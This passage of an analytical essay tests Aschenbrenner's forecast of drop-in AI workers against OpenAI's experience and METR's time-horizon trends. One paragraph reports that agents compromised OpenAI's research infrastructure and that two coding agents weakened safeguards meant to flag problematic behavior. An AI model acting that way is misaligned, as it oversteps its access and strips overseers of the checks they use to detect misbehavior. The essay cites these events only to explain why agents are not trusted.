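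A model may fail to replace an employee because it can't do the work, or because the employer hasn't given it the access, permission or procedures it needs. The second obstacle should be unusually small at OpenAI, where the work is mostly on computers, the staff know how to use agents, and the company makes the models itself. If agents there still complete only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, slow adoption is unlikely to be the main reason.

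Lack of trust in agents remains an obstacle even at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with significant restrictions. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior. An agent may be able to do a job and still be too risky to leave unsupervised. Employers could remove such restrictions at any time, but giving an agent a longer context window or another tool wouldn't make that safe.

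Aschenbrenner expected the economic effects to be delayed because companies would have to do a lot of tedious work to fit intermediate models into their procedures. A drop-in worker, which they could use almost immediately, might arrive before they had made full use of earlier models. The economic value of AI would then jump, which he called a "sonic boom". He also allowed that society or regulators might slow adoption in fields such as medicine and law.

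No such jump can happen until there is a drop-in worker, so this part of the forecast remains untested. OpenAI's experience shows that people can adopt intermediate models quickly where the work already consists of code and files. The same agent would probably take longer to become useful in a hospital or a factory office, where much more would have to change first.

### The forecast and its route

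On long, well-specified tasks, the forecast is on course. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 500 hours by the end of 2027, or three months of full-time work, which is longer than the projects Aschenbrenner described. On OpenAI's own tasks, doubling every five months from 2.2 hours would bring the horizon to only about 15 hours by then, or two working days. An agent that finished half of its two-day assignments without help would be very useful, but it would not be a replacement for an employee.

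Onboarding has partly worked, mainly for questions about a company's technical systems. Evidence from OpenAI and Epoch AI counts against the claim that models can already do whole jobs. But both are research organizations whose employees do difficult work, so models may come closer to doing simpler office jobs in full.

Progress also took a different route from the one in the essay, which relied heavily on fixing basic limits. Longer reasoning and computer use proved essential, as he expected, but developers achieved them with large amounts of new training. METR's chart compares successive models that differ in pretraining, post-training and scaffolds, so its steep trend is not a measure of unhobbling.

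The uneven progress fits that history of training. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, and models have advanced furthest on coding and mathematics. If models had mainly lacked time to think and access to a computer, providing both should have helped more evenly across tasks, including those that require judgment. Models' improvement at designing evaluations is some evidence against the training explanation. METR's staff scored those designs, so developers had no simple automatic check to train on, yet the best model's designs went from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year.
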